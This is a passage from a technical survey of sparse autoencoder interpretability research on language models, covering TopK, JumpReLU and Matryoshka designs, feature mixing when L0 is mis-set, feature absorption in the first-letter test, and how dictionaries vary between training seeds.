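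Firing regions can suggest a hierarchy that the data lack. Zhang and colleagues studied partly overlapping clusters with no parent-child relations. For each cluster, they took the latents that fired on all of it and mapped where those latents fired together. For inner clusters, this region also covered 92–95% of the neighboring clusters farther out. For outer clusters, it covered 70–73% of their inner neighbors. A half-space that contains an inner cluster tends to extend outward, so the inner concept looks like a general category and the outer one like a special case of it.

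### Axes with two ends

All the constraint sets so far exclude negative activations. Zhu and colleagues argue that this cuts some features in half. Suppose a model represents grammatical gender along one axis, with "man" at $+w$ and "woman" at $-w$. A latent with decoder direction $w$ and a non-negative activation can represent only the "man" end. Without a second latent pointing the opposite way, the dictionary loses the "woman" end.

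The proposed remedy, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. In the two-latent example with $k = 1$, the first latent then fires in two opposite wedges, from -45 to 45 degrees and from 135 to 225. The two latents together cover the whole plane, whereas under ordinary TopK neither fires between 180 and 270 degrees. AbsTopK also complicates matching latents by cosine similarity. If two TopK latents point in opposite directions and one has a cosine of 1 with an AbsTopK latent, the other has a cosine of -1. The usual procedure would rate that as the worst possible match, even though the AbsTopK latent fires in both directions.

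Zhu and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK autoencoders on four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B, and AbsTopK reconstructed the activations best at most sparsity levels. Their direct evidence about the latents is a case study of sentence pairs that differ in a single word, in which one latent has a positive activation on "man" and a negative one on "woman". The example makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common such axes are. Counting opposite-pointing pairs of latents in ordinary TopK dictionaries would help estimate this. Splitting an axis into two latents takes up a second place in the dictionary but needs no more active latents per token, since a token sits at only one end. A signed latent may also join two things that the model keeps separate, if their directions happen to be nearly opposite.

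### Features that occur together

In the cluster experiments, each point belongs to exactly one cluster, but sparse autoencoders are used to separate features in superposition, which can occur together. For example, a token can be in French, inside a quotation and part of a person's name. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and say that their argument about shapes still holds when concepts overlap.

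It does hold, since the derivations concern only the encoder, but the ranking of the architectures depends on the data. Suppose the three latents at 0, 90 and -45 degrees now stand for features that can occur together. An activation with the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1 is the point $(2, 1)$, and the pre-activations are 2, 1 and about 0.71. The third feature is absent, so its 0.71 is interference. ReLU fires all three latents, and TopK with $k = 1$ misses the second feature. TopK with $k = 2$ and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 both fire only the first two latents, which is correct. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the pre-activations are 1, 0 and 0.71. JumpReLU then correctly fires only the first latent, while TopK with $k = 2$ wrongly fires the third as well.

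A half-space suits features like these because it includes any input with enough of the feature, whatever else is present. Such features are difficult for SpaDE, because the sum of two features may lie far from the prototypes of both, and a separate prototype for every combination would soon use up the dictionary.

Tests with overlapping concepts in language models partly support this. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and measured how strongly each concept correlated with its best latent. TopK was among the best of the methods that learn without labels, though it was weaker on positive sentiment. SpaDE was not among the best, but its scores held steady as Mueller and colleagues raised the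 correlation between two of the concepts in the training data to as much as 0.5. In every architecture they tested, most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A simple classifier generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy stopped improving.

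## Correlated features in Gemma 2: what happens when too few or too many latents may fire

In the last section's example, TopK with $k = 1$ missed the second feature at the point $(2, 1)$ because two features were present and only one latent could fire. The latents' directions were fixed in that example, but in training they can move to compensate for the missing features, and a latent may then represent a mixture of features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied this effect on artificial data with known features, then looked for signs of it in BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B.

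### Five features and slightly too few latents

The smallest test used five features, with directions at right angles in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so inputs contained two features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this average the true L0. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five feature directions exactly. At an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0. This run started from the correct solution, so a bad starting point can't explain the mixing. With a negative correlation, the four latents picked up a negative component of feature 0, and with no correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the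 latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative correlations may be more common than positive ones in language, since most topics have nothing to do with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

### Why the wrong directions reconstruct better

A calculation in the paper's appendix shows how mixing features can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose two features are at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. The first occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent may fire. If it points along the first feature, it misses the second completely whenever both are present. It could instead mix the two features in proportions 0.6 and 0.4.

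| Direction of the latent | Error, first feature alone | Error, both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mixture, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixture is close to the best possible direction, which lies about 32 degrees away from the first feature.

The appendix also includes a proof of a more general result for TopK. Suppose the latent for feature $i$ tilts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ toward feature $j$. On inputs where $j$ is present but TopK doesn't select its latent, the error falls by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the error rises by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough tilt, the decrease is larger than the increase, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss, and training moves away from it.

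The proof doesn't quite match the experiments. It predicts that any two features that occur together will mix, whether or not they are correlated, and always with a positive sign. The mismatch is probably because the proof leaves out the decoder bias, which can add the average missing amount of a feature to every reconstruction. Tilting a latent then helps only if the feature is missing more often, or less often, than average when that latent fires. Uncorrelated features would therefore not mix, and negatively correlated features would mix with a negative sign.

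A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder that the researchers built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. The usual way to compare architectures is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. Below the true L0, this method ranks a dictionary of mixtures above the correct one, so an architecture could achieve a lower curve by mixing features more effectively.

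### Too many latents

At an L0 of 18, the same 50-feature model also gave wrong directions, but many latents were still correct, whereas every latent was affected at an L0 of 5. The cause is also different: an earlier blog post on a similar 20-feature model, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, suggests that when more latents may fire than the data require, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the input perfectly.

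Suppose $A$ and $B$ are features at right angles, and the decoder directions are $A - 0.3B$ and $B$ (ignoring their lengths). Adding 0.3 of the second direction to the first gives back $A$. This takes two latents where the correct dictionary needs one, but if two may fire, both dictionaries reconstruct $A$ with zero error. BatchTopK has no other loss term that would favor the correct dictionary.

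In the blog post's model, which had a true L0 of about 5, some latents were slightly wrong when the autoencoder's L0 was 6, and most were badly wrong when it was 8. The worst-affected latents were those for rare features when L0 was too high and those for frequent features when it was too low. Starting training with L0 too high does less lasting harm than starting with it too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the 50-feature autoencoder learned the correct features, but many latents remained wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

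### Detecting mixtures without knowing the features

For a real language model nobody has a list of true features to compare the latents with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compare the decoder directions with each other and average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Here $N$ is the width of the dictionary and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If two otherwise unrelated latents contain the same feature, with components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. Components of 0.3 give a similarity of 0.09, well above the average absolute similarity of about 0.017 between random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Components of 0.1 give only 0.01, which is below that average, so slight mixing is harder to detect.

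In the 50-feature model, the similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The JumpReLU autoencoders also tended to reach an L0 near 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties. This may be because the threshold gradient, described in the first section, is proportional to the number of pre-activations near the threshold. In this artificial data, a feature is either absent or clearly present, so few pre-activations fall in between. The effect should be weaker in a language model, where features vary more in strength and interfere with each other.

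### BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B

For the main comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained both designs on a billion tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at many values of L0. They also tested the latents with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier recognizes a concept from a few latents, here 16.

At low L0, the two designs behaved alike, with high decoder similarity and poor probing results. The similarity was lowest near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At higher L0, the similarity rose much less for JumpReLU, whose latents also remained much better for probing. For both designs, probing worked best just above the L0 at which the similarity started to climb steeply. The researchers had seen the same pattern in BatchTopK autoencoders for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and for Llama 3.2 1B, again at an L0 around 200. On layer 5, though,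 the similarity stayed nearly constant over a long range above that point. They consider decoder similarity more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is far too low than for finding the exact optimum.

The different minima alone don't show that the two designs learned different latents, since the study didn't match latents between them. The average also includes dead latents, and one design may have more of them than the other. At an L0 of about 380, *ClasSAE* (2026) found that 71% of BatchTopK latents fired at least once on the test data, compared with 58% for JumpReLU and 46% for TopK. The probing results are better evidence that the latents differ at high L0, because dead latents don't help a classifier.

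### Thresholds, biases and the penalty

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU handles a high L0 better because each of its latents has its own threshold. A single L0 might be too high for some latents and too low for others, and separate thresholds could keep each latent near its correct cutoff.

The researchers tested whether latents were mixing features by projecting activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK autoencoders. If latents are mixtures, an arbitrary activation should have larger positive and negative projections on them, which would widen the distribution around zero. The distribution was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750 it was even narrower, but a second group of large positive projections had appeared. The researchers read this as a sign that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed.

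An appendix compares the learned thresholds and encoder biases. BatchTopK's shared threshold was much higher than the typical JumpReLU threshold and fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower threshold lets more latents fire. JumpReLU's average threshold rose with L0, perhaps offsetting the encoder biases, which also rose. The JumpReLU thresholds also spread further apart as L0 rose, which fits the idea that different latents need different thresholds.

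BatchTopK's encoder biases, meanwhile, varied far more than JumpReLU's. This matters because a bias can do part of a threshold's job. A BatchTopK latent with bias $b_i$ and shared threshold $\tau$ fires when

$$w_i \cdot x > \tau - b_i$$

so it does have a cutoff of its own. What it lacks is a way to move the cutoff without also changing how strongly it fires, since its activation is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. It is therefore too strong to say, as the paper does, that BatchTopK cannot adjust the firing threshold of each latent. The real difference may be that JumpReLU can set cutoff and strength separately, or that its thresholds receive a gradient of their own.

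The sparsity penalty is another possible explanation. The JumpReLU autoencoders used a training recipe from Anthropic, whose penalty rises smoothly with a latent's activation and then levels off. Unlike the L0 penalty described earlier, it also sends gradients to the encoder and decoder. Even a weak penalty of this kind would favor the correct dictionary over the one with $A - 0.3B$, which needs an extra latent to represent $A$. BatchTopK does not penalize the extra latent as long as the total number of active latents stays within its limit. Training JumpReLU with a single shared threshold and the same penalty would show which explanation is right.

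### Swapping the activation function after training

Another way to separate the activation function from the learned weights is to train a dictionary with one function and use it with another. In 2024, the OpenAI team that trained the 16-million-latent dictionary took autoencoders trained with TopK and replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU. The threshold gave equally good reconstruction when the resulting L0 was no higher than the $k$ used in training, but worse reconstruction than TopK when L0 was higher. For autoencoders trained with ReLU, the choice between TopK and a threshold made no difference.

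The same team found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. The stronger penalty must therefore have affected the weights or the firing strengths. Re-optimising the strengths alone, as in the team's shrinkage test, closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK.

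Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, ran the swap on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 64. For TopK, the swap raised the unexplained share of the variance from 14.2% to 14.9%, which is the small loss mentioned in the first section. BatchTopK, which already resembles a shared threshold, improved by 0.0013. At a fixed L0, then, reconstruction depends mainly on the trained weights and very little on which of these functions is applied afterwards.

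Different latents may still fire on a given token after the swap. In the first section's two-token example, TopK and a threshold selected different latents from identical pre-activations, and two such selections can reconstruct about equally well. Explained variance doesn't measure how many of the latents' original firings remain after the swap, which someone interpreting individual latents would need to know.

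Changing L0 after training has a larger effect. Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with $k = 128$ and then allowed only 64 or 32 latents to fire. Many latents became almost dead, firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained at the lower L0 from the start had fewer such latents. Latents that had made small but useful contributions no longer ranked high enough to fire.

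To avoid this, Balagansky and colleagues trained a single TopK autoencoder on the average reconstruction loss over every limit from 1 to 128. It kept more latents alive and reconstructed at least as well as autoencoders trained for one limit. It is less clear whether it also avoids mixtures, because the low limits in the average reward mixing. In the blog post's 20-feature model, some mixing remained when the losses for L0s of 4 and 8 had equal weight. That model's autoencoder recovered the true features when the loss for 8 had 20 times the weight of the loss for 4.

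### How often latents fire

Dictionaries with the same average L0 can still differ in how often their individual latents fire. In 2024, the Google DeepMind team that introduced JumpReLU autoencoders measured this on Gemma 2 9B with gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each, using 10,000 text sequences.

TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, and JumpReLU had no more of them than TopK. In dictionaries with an L0 of about 70, these latents formed a small separate group in the distributions of firing frequency for TopK and JumpReLU. The gated dictionaries had no such group, but had more latents that fired on between 1% and 10% of tokens.

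The very frequent latents always made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, or fewer than about 80 latents. That is few compared with the width, but in dictionaries whose L0 was below 100, 80 such latents would account for at least 8 of the latents active on an average token. The very frequent latents became rare at the lowest L0s.

The gated result also helps separate the effect of the activation function from that of the training loss. Since these gated autoencoders had shared encoder directions, they could compute the same functions as JumpReLU ones, so the difference in firing frequencies must come from training. A plausible cause is the L1 penalty, which is very large for a latent that fires both often and strongly. The original gated training also left about 40% of latents dead at layer 20, while TopK and JumpReLU had few dead latents.

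### Is there a correct L0?

*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a blog post that accompanied an earlier version of *Sparse but Wrong*, makes the strongest version of the claim, that the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the data. A reader of the other post agreed that researchers should look for a correct L0, but only insofar as they want to recover the model's true features. Someone who wants a compact description of the activations might reasonably choose a different L0.

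The correct L0 depends on the width of the dictionary, even when the only goal is to recover features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were present on average. Even then, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. Dictionaries for language models are probably too narrow in the same way, so a correct L0 would reduce this mixing but not eliminate it.

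The best L0 is even less clear on more realistic artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, with an average of 34 present in each activation. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents at L0s from 15 to 45. No design recovered the features well at any setting, though an L0 of about 25 seemed good for most. Raising L0 made latents fire on more of the inputs that contained their feature, but also on more inputs that didn't. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical F1 scores at L0s of 20 and 25. The best F1 score of any design was about 0.88, while classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

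*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that the best L0 also depends on the measure. As L0 rose, the F1 scores of ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK latents fell steadily, while the match between decoder directions and true features stayed level or improved. A lower L0 may therefore make latents fire more accurately but leave their directions less closely matched to the true features.

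Some newer designs vary the number of active latents from input to input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets this number from an estimate of the text's complexity, within a range the researcher chooses, and *SoftSAE* (2026) learns it for each input during training. In the *ClasSAE* comparison, however, a design that sets L0 automatically reached a surprisingly high value of about 1,184, three times the value set for the others.

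Most public autoencoders appear to let too few latents fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B needs an L0 of 200 to 250, but most of the autoencoders they surveyed on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100. If their estimate is right, many of the latents that researchers study are mixtures, whether they come from BatchTopK or JumpReLU autoencoders. JumpReLU's advantage appears only at L0s that few published autoencoders use.

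## The first-letter test: when a specific latent takes over from a general one

The last section dealt with features that tend to occur together, but sometimes one feature always implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, for example, although most words that start with S are not "short". With a hierarchy like this, an autoencoder can learn a latent that appears to track the general feature but doesn't fire on some of its cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure absorption and studied it through spelling, where it is easy to check whether a latent should have fired.

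### A gap in the latent for S

The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B and its Gemma Scope autoencoders, which are JumpReLU dictionaries, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe (a linear classifier) for each letter on the residual stream at the new word, then looked for latents that detected the same letter. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates, but no dictionary's latents classified the words as well as the probes did.

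One of these candidates, latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary, detects an initial S with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, and it also fires on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

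To find out whether the model relies on that component, the researchers ablated each latent (set its activation to zero) and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 caused a drop of more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, it no longer had a significant effect. So on this word, the first-letter information came from the latent for "short".

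### Telling absorption from splitting

A general latent can also divide cleanly, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023 as feature splitting. In a layer 0 dictionary, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each latent has a simple description that fits its cases, and together they cover the letter. After absorption, however, the general latent's simple description is wrong for scattered words, and its strongest examples don't show which ones.

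Chanin and colleagues first check for splitting. They train a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. An extra latent counts as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01.

The test then collects the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no latent in the split activates. Such a word counts as absorbed if one latent's ablation effect exceeds every other latent's by at least 1 and that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

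This count is conservative because it misses words where several latents share the general feature and words where the general latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt and ablating anything at the word has little effect. The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 dictionaries for two other models and TopK dictionaries for one of them. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the rate was higher at larger widths and lower L0.

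### What absorption saves

Let $g$ and $s$ be the directions of a general and a specific feature, at right angles and of length one. Some inputs are $g$ alone and others are $g + s$, but $s$ never occurs without $g$. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct all of these inputs exactly:

| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Latents active on $g+s$ | L1 on $g+s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $g$ and $s$ | 2 | 2 |
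| Absorbed | $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 |

On $g$ alone, one latent in each dictionary fires with strength 1. In the absorbed dictionary, the general latent must not fire on $g + s$. The encoder direction $g - s$ meets this requirement because its dot product is 1 with $g$ and 0 with $g + s$.

Cosine similarity is a poor measure of this difference. The general latents of the two dictionaries have identical decoder directions, and their encoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. The specific latents have identical encoder directions, and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. Both pairs would pass the usual threshold of 0.7, even though one general latent fires on every case of its feature and the other doesn't fire on any of the specific cases.

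An **L1 penalty** rewards absorption on every specific input, by $0.59\lambda$. It also rewards each small step on the way. Suppose the specific latent has taken over a share $\delta$ of the general feature. The general latent then fires at $1 - \delta$, and the total L1 is

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. (In the proof by Chanin and colleagues it falls from 2 to 1, because they let the decoder column grow longer than one.) The saving is larger when the specific feature is strong. If $s$ has strength 5, the L1 falls from 6 to 5.10, which is nearly the whole cost of firing the general latent.

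Absorption reduces an **L0 penalty** by a full $\lambda$, but only once the general latent is completely inactive on $g + s$. Partial steps towards absorption don't reduce it. In JumpReLU training, the penalty also provides no gradient to the encoder, where the $-s$ component has to appear. The absorbed dictionary therefore has the lower loss, but the penalty alone doesn't lead training smoothly towards it. The Gemma Scope dictionaries still ended up with absorption, perhaps because latents start training as mixtures and some never separate.

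With **TopK**, absorption reduces error only when the budget is tight. If $k = 2$ and the input is $g + s$, the separate and absorbed dictionaries both have zero error, so the objective favors neither. If a third feature of strength 1 is also present, the separate dictionary has to leave one feature out, for an error of 1, while the absorbed dictionary still has zero error. A BatchTopK budget is less likely to have room to spare, because an active latent saved on one token can be used on any other token in the batch.

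Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data. An L1 autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature. Absorption was partial when the general feature varied in strength. The general latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength was 0.75. The absorbing latent combines the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent represents any remaining strength of the general feature. Weaker absorption appeared even when 5% of the specific feature's occurrences came without the general one.

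A BatchTopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ also showed clear absorption on data with 12 features. The stated probabilities imply an average of 2.14 features per input, slightly more than the average of two latents the autoencoder could activate. The experiment doesn't show what happens when $k$ is large enough to cover the features present.

### Seven training methods on one layer

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the test on more than 200 autoencoders. They trained seven designs on the same data in the same order, at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and at target L0s from 20 to 640. The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

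Their absorption score drops the ablation step, so it works at any layer, and it counts partial absorption. For each word, $M$ is the amount of the probe direction that the letter's main latents contribute and $A$ is the amount that other latents contribute. If the main latents fall short of the amount in the activation itself, the score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. On $g + s$, the absorbed dictionary scores 1 and the separate one scores 0. The default settings are permissive, since any latent with a positive component along the probe direction can add to $A$. Some of the score may therefore come from chance overlap between directions, and without ablation nothing shows that the model uses what the other latents contribute.

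At the largest width, ReLU autoencoders had the most absorption and Matryoshka autoencoders, which the next part explains, had the least. The gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs came in between, as did p-annealing, a ReLU design whose penalty moves from L1 towards L0 during training. P-annealing consistently showed less absorption than the gated design, but the gated design preserved the model's predictions better. The ReLU result fits the derivation, because absorption lowers the L1 penalty on every specific input and at every step.

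The clearest numbers come from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, who compared their design with the SAEBench dictionaries. These are the results at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

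Both dictionaries use the same activation function and hyperparameters, so the difference comes from the training loss. In SAEBench, changing the activation function never had an effect this large. Karvonen and colleagues found that hierarchical designs led on absorption by 30–40%, and that the other newer designs were hard to tell apart on most of their measures.

Absorption grew with dictionary width in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and it shrank as L0 rose. Only a more specific latent, such as one for "short", can absorb the "starts with S" feature, and a wider dictionary has room for more such latents.

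The ranking of ReLU also depended on the training recipe. In the benchmark's first release, described in the blog post *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), ReLU autoencoders showed less absorption than the others. After the team improved the ReLU training, these autoencoders showed the most. The team attributes the earlier result to many dead latents, which made those first dictionaries narrower in practice than their nominal width. Two designs with the same nominal width may therefore not be matched for this test.

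### How Matryoshka training changes the incentive

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct the activation several times over. The first attempt uses only the first $m_1$ latents, the next uses the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

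Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Bussmann and colleagues used five values of $m$ on Gemma 2 2B: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK chooses the active latents once, across the whole dictionary.

Suppose the general latent is in the first group and the specific latent is in the last. On $g + s$, the four smaller reconstructions can't use the specific latent. With separate latents, each of them reproduces $g$ but misses $s$, for an error of 1. With absorption, the general latent doesn't fire, so each of them misses both features, for an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the loss on this input. It still frees a place in the budget for another feature, but that feature would have to be strong, or have a latent in an early group, to offset the increase.

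This protection works only across group boundaries. If both latents are in the first 2,048, every reconstruction includes both and the old incentive remains. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, which would sometimes put a boundary between any two given latents. However, fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma.

For a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general latent that still fired on both names.

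In Gemma, the nested loss reduced explained variance by two percentage points and increased training time by about 50%. It may also change the directions that latents learn. The smallest dictionary is narrow, and latents in narrow dictionaries pick up parts of features that have no latent of their own, as the last section described. If a fraction $q$ of the general inputs also contain $s$, a lone general latent that fires with strength 1 reconstructs them best with the direction $g + qs$. For "short" among all words starting with S, $q$ is tiny. If a specific feature were present in half of the general inputs, $q$ would be larger and the nested loss would pull the general latent away from $g$.

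### Tests from 2026

Newer results mostly support the advantage of Matryoshka training. *Tree SAE* (2026) introduces another hierarchical design and finds that this design and Matryoshka both beat TopK on absorption and splitting, across sparsity levels and layers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared architectures on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset in which 10,880 of the features belong to known hierarchies. Matryoshka latents matched the true features best, despite poor explained variance. Matryoshka's lead disappeared at low L0, apparently because many latents died.

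The *Tree SAE* comparison also includes matching pursuit autoencoders, which had significantly more absorption than TopK. These choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, which probably makes absorption easy. When the input is $g + s$, the latent $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ has the highest score, so it is chosen first. Subtracting its contribution leaves nothing of $g$, so the general latent does not activate, even without a learned $-s$ component.

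More training data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK and ReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Dictionaries trained on less data often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens. This fits the argument that absorption lowers the training loss, since longer training only brings a dictionary closer to the lowest loss.

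The absorption metric itself has had less scrutiny. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of the SAEBench evaluations but omits absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. Two of the audited evaluations failed, and both had favored Matryoshka. One of them, spurious correlation removal, was the other measure on which hierarchical designs led by 30–40%. The audit also found that, on most measures, similar autoencoders differed mainly because of noise from seeds and training checkpoints. A gap of 0.44 in absorption is unlikely to be noise, but the order of the gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs could be.

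The absorption test also covers only 26 concepts, all about spelling. We don't know how often a latent for a concept like deception has such gaps, though gaps there would matter most.

### Is any level of splitting the right one?

Absorption makes a latent's description false, so it is fairly clearly a defect. Splitting is harder to judge, because one latent for the letter L and separate latents for "l" and "L" are both accurate. Whether splitting is a defect depends on whether some dictionary splits features exactly as far as the model does.

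*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests this idea with meta-autoencoders, which are second sparse autoencoders that take the decoder directions of the first as inputs and rewrite each as a sum of a few parts. One meta-autoencoder split a latent for "Einstein" into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These parts resembled latents in smaller dictionaries, so the larger dictionary's latents were partly combinations of those in a smaller one.

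The L1 penalty can favor specific latents over general ones even when the features have no hierarchy. Take three colors and three shapes, where color doesn't imply shape. Six latents can describe any colored shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, and the L1 falls from 2 to 1.41 as before. This requires only enough width for the three extra latents.

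Larger dictionaries also find new features. The same researchers added latents one at a time from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents to one of 768. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, while more similar latents tended to make it worse because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice. Bussmann and colleagues cite this work as finding that only about a third of the latents are new when the width doubles.

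A meta-autoencoder can't determine what the model's own units are, because it also has a width and a sparsity level, and different settings would presumably give different parts. Splitting "Einstein" into "scientist" and "Germany" doesn't show that the model uses those parts separately. Ablations like the one on "short" are better evidence, but each covers only one component in one task. The paper recommends trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. A Matryoshka dictionary holds several levels at once, which makes that choice less pressing, though the researcher still decides where to divide the levels.

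## GPT-2 retrained many times: which architectures find the same latents again

Retraining one architecture from a different seed changes some of its latents, as the first section noted, but the last two sections mostly treated each architecture as if it produced a single, fixed dictionary. A difference between two architectures can be attributed to architecture only if it is larger than the difference between seeds. For example, with width, L0 and training data held equal, a smaller share of TopK latents must reappear in a ReLU run than in another TopK run.

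Seed dependence also limits what we can learn about the model from a dictionary, because if different runs give different dictionaries, they can't all have recovered the model's true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

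### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents were shared under the strict definition from the first section, which requires both encoder and decoder directions to match. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. An undated companion post from EleutherAI, their research group, reports 53% for the same Pythia layer, width and number of tokens. Neither the paper nor the post explains the difference, so the trends are probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

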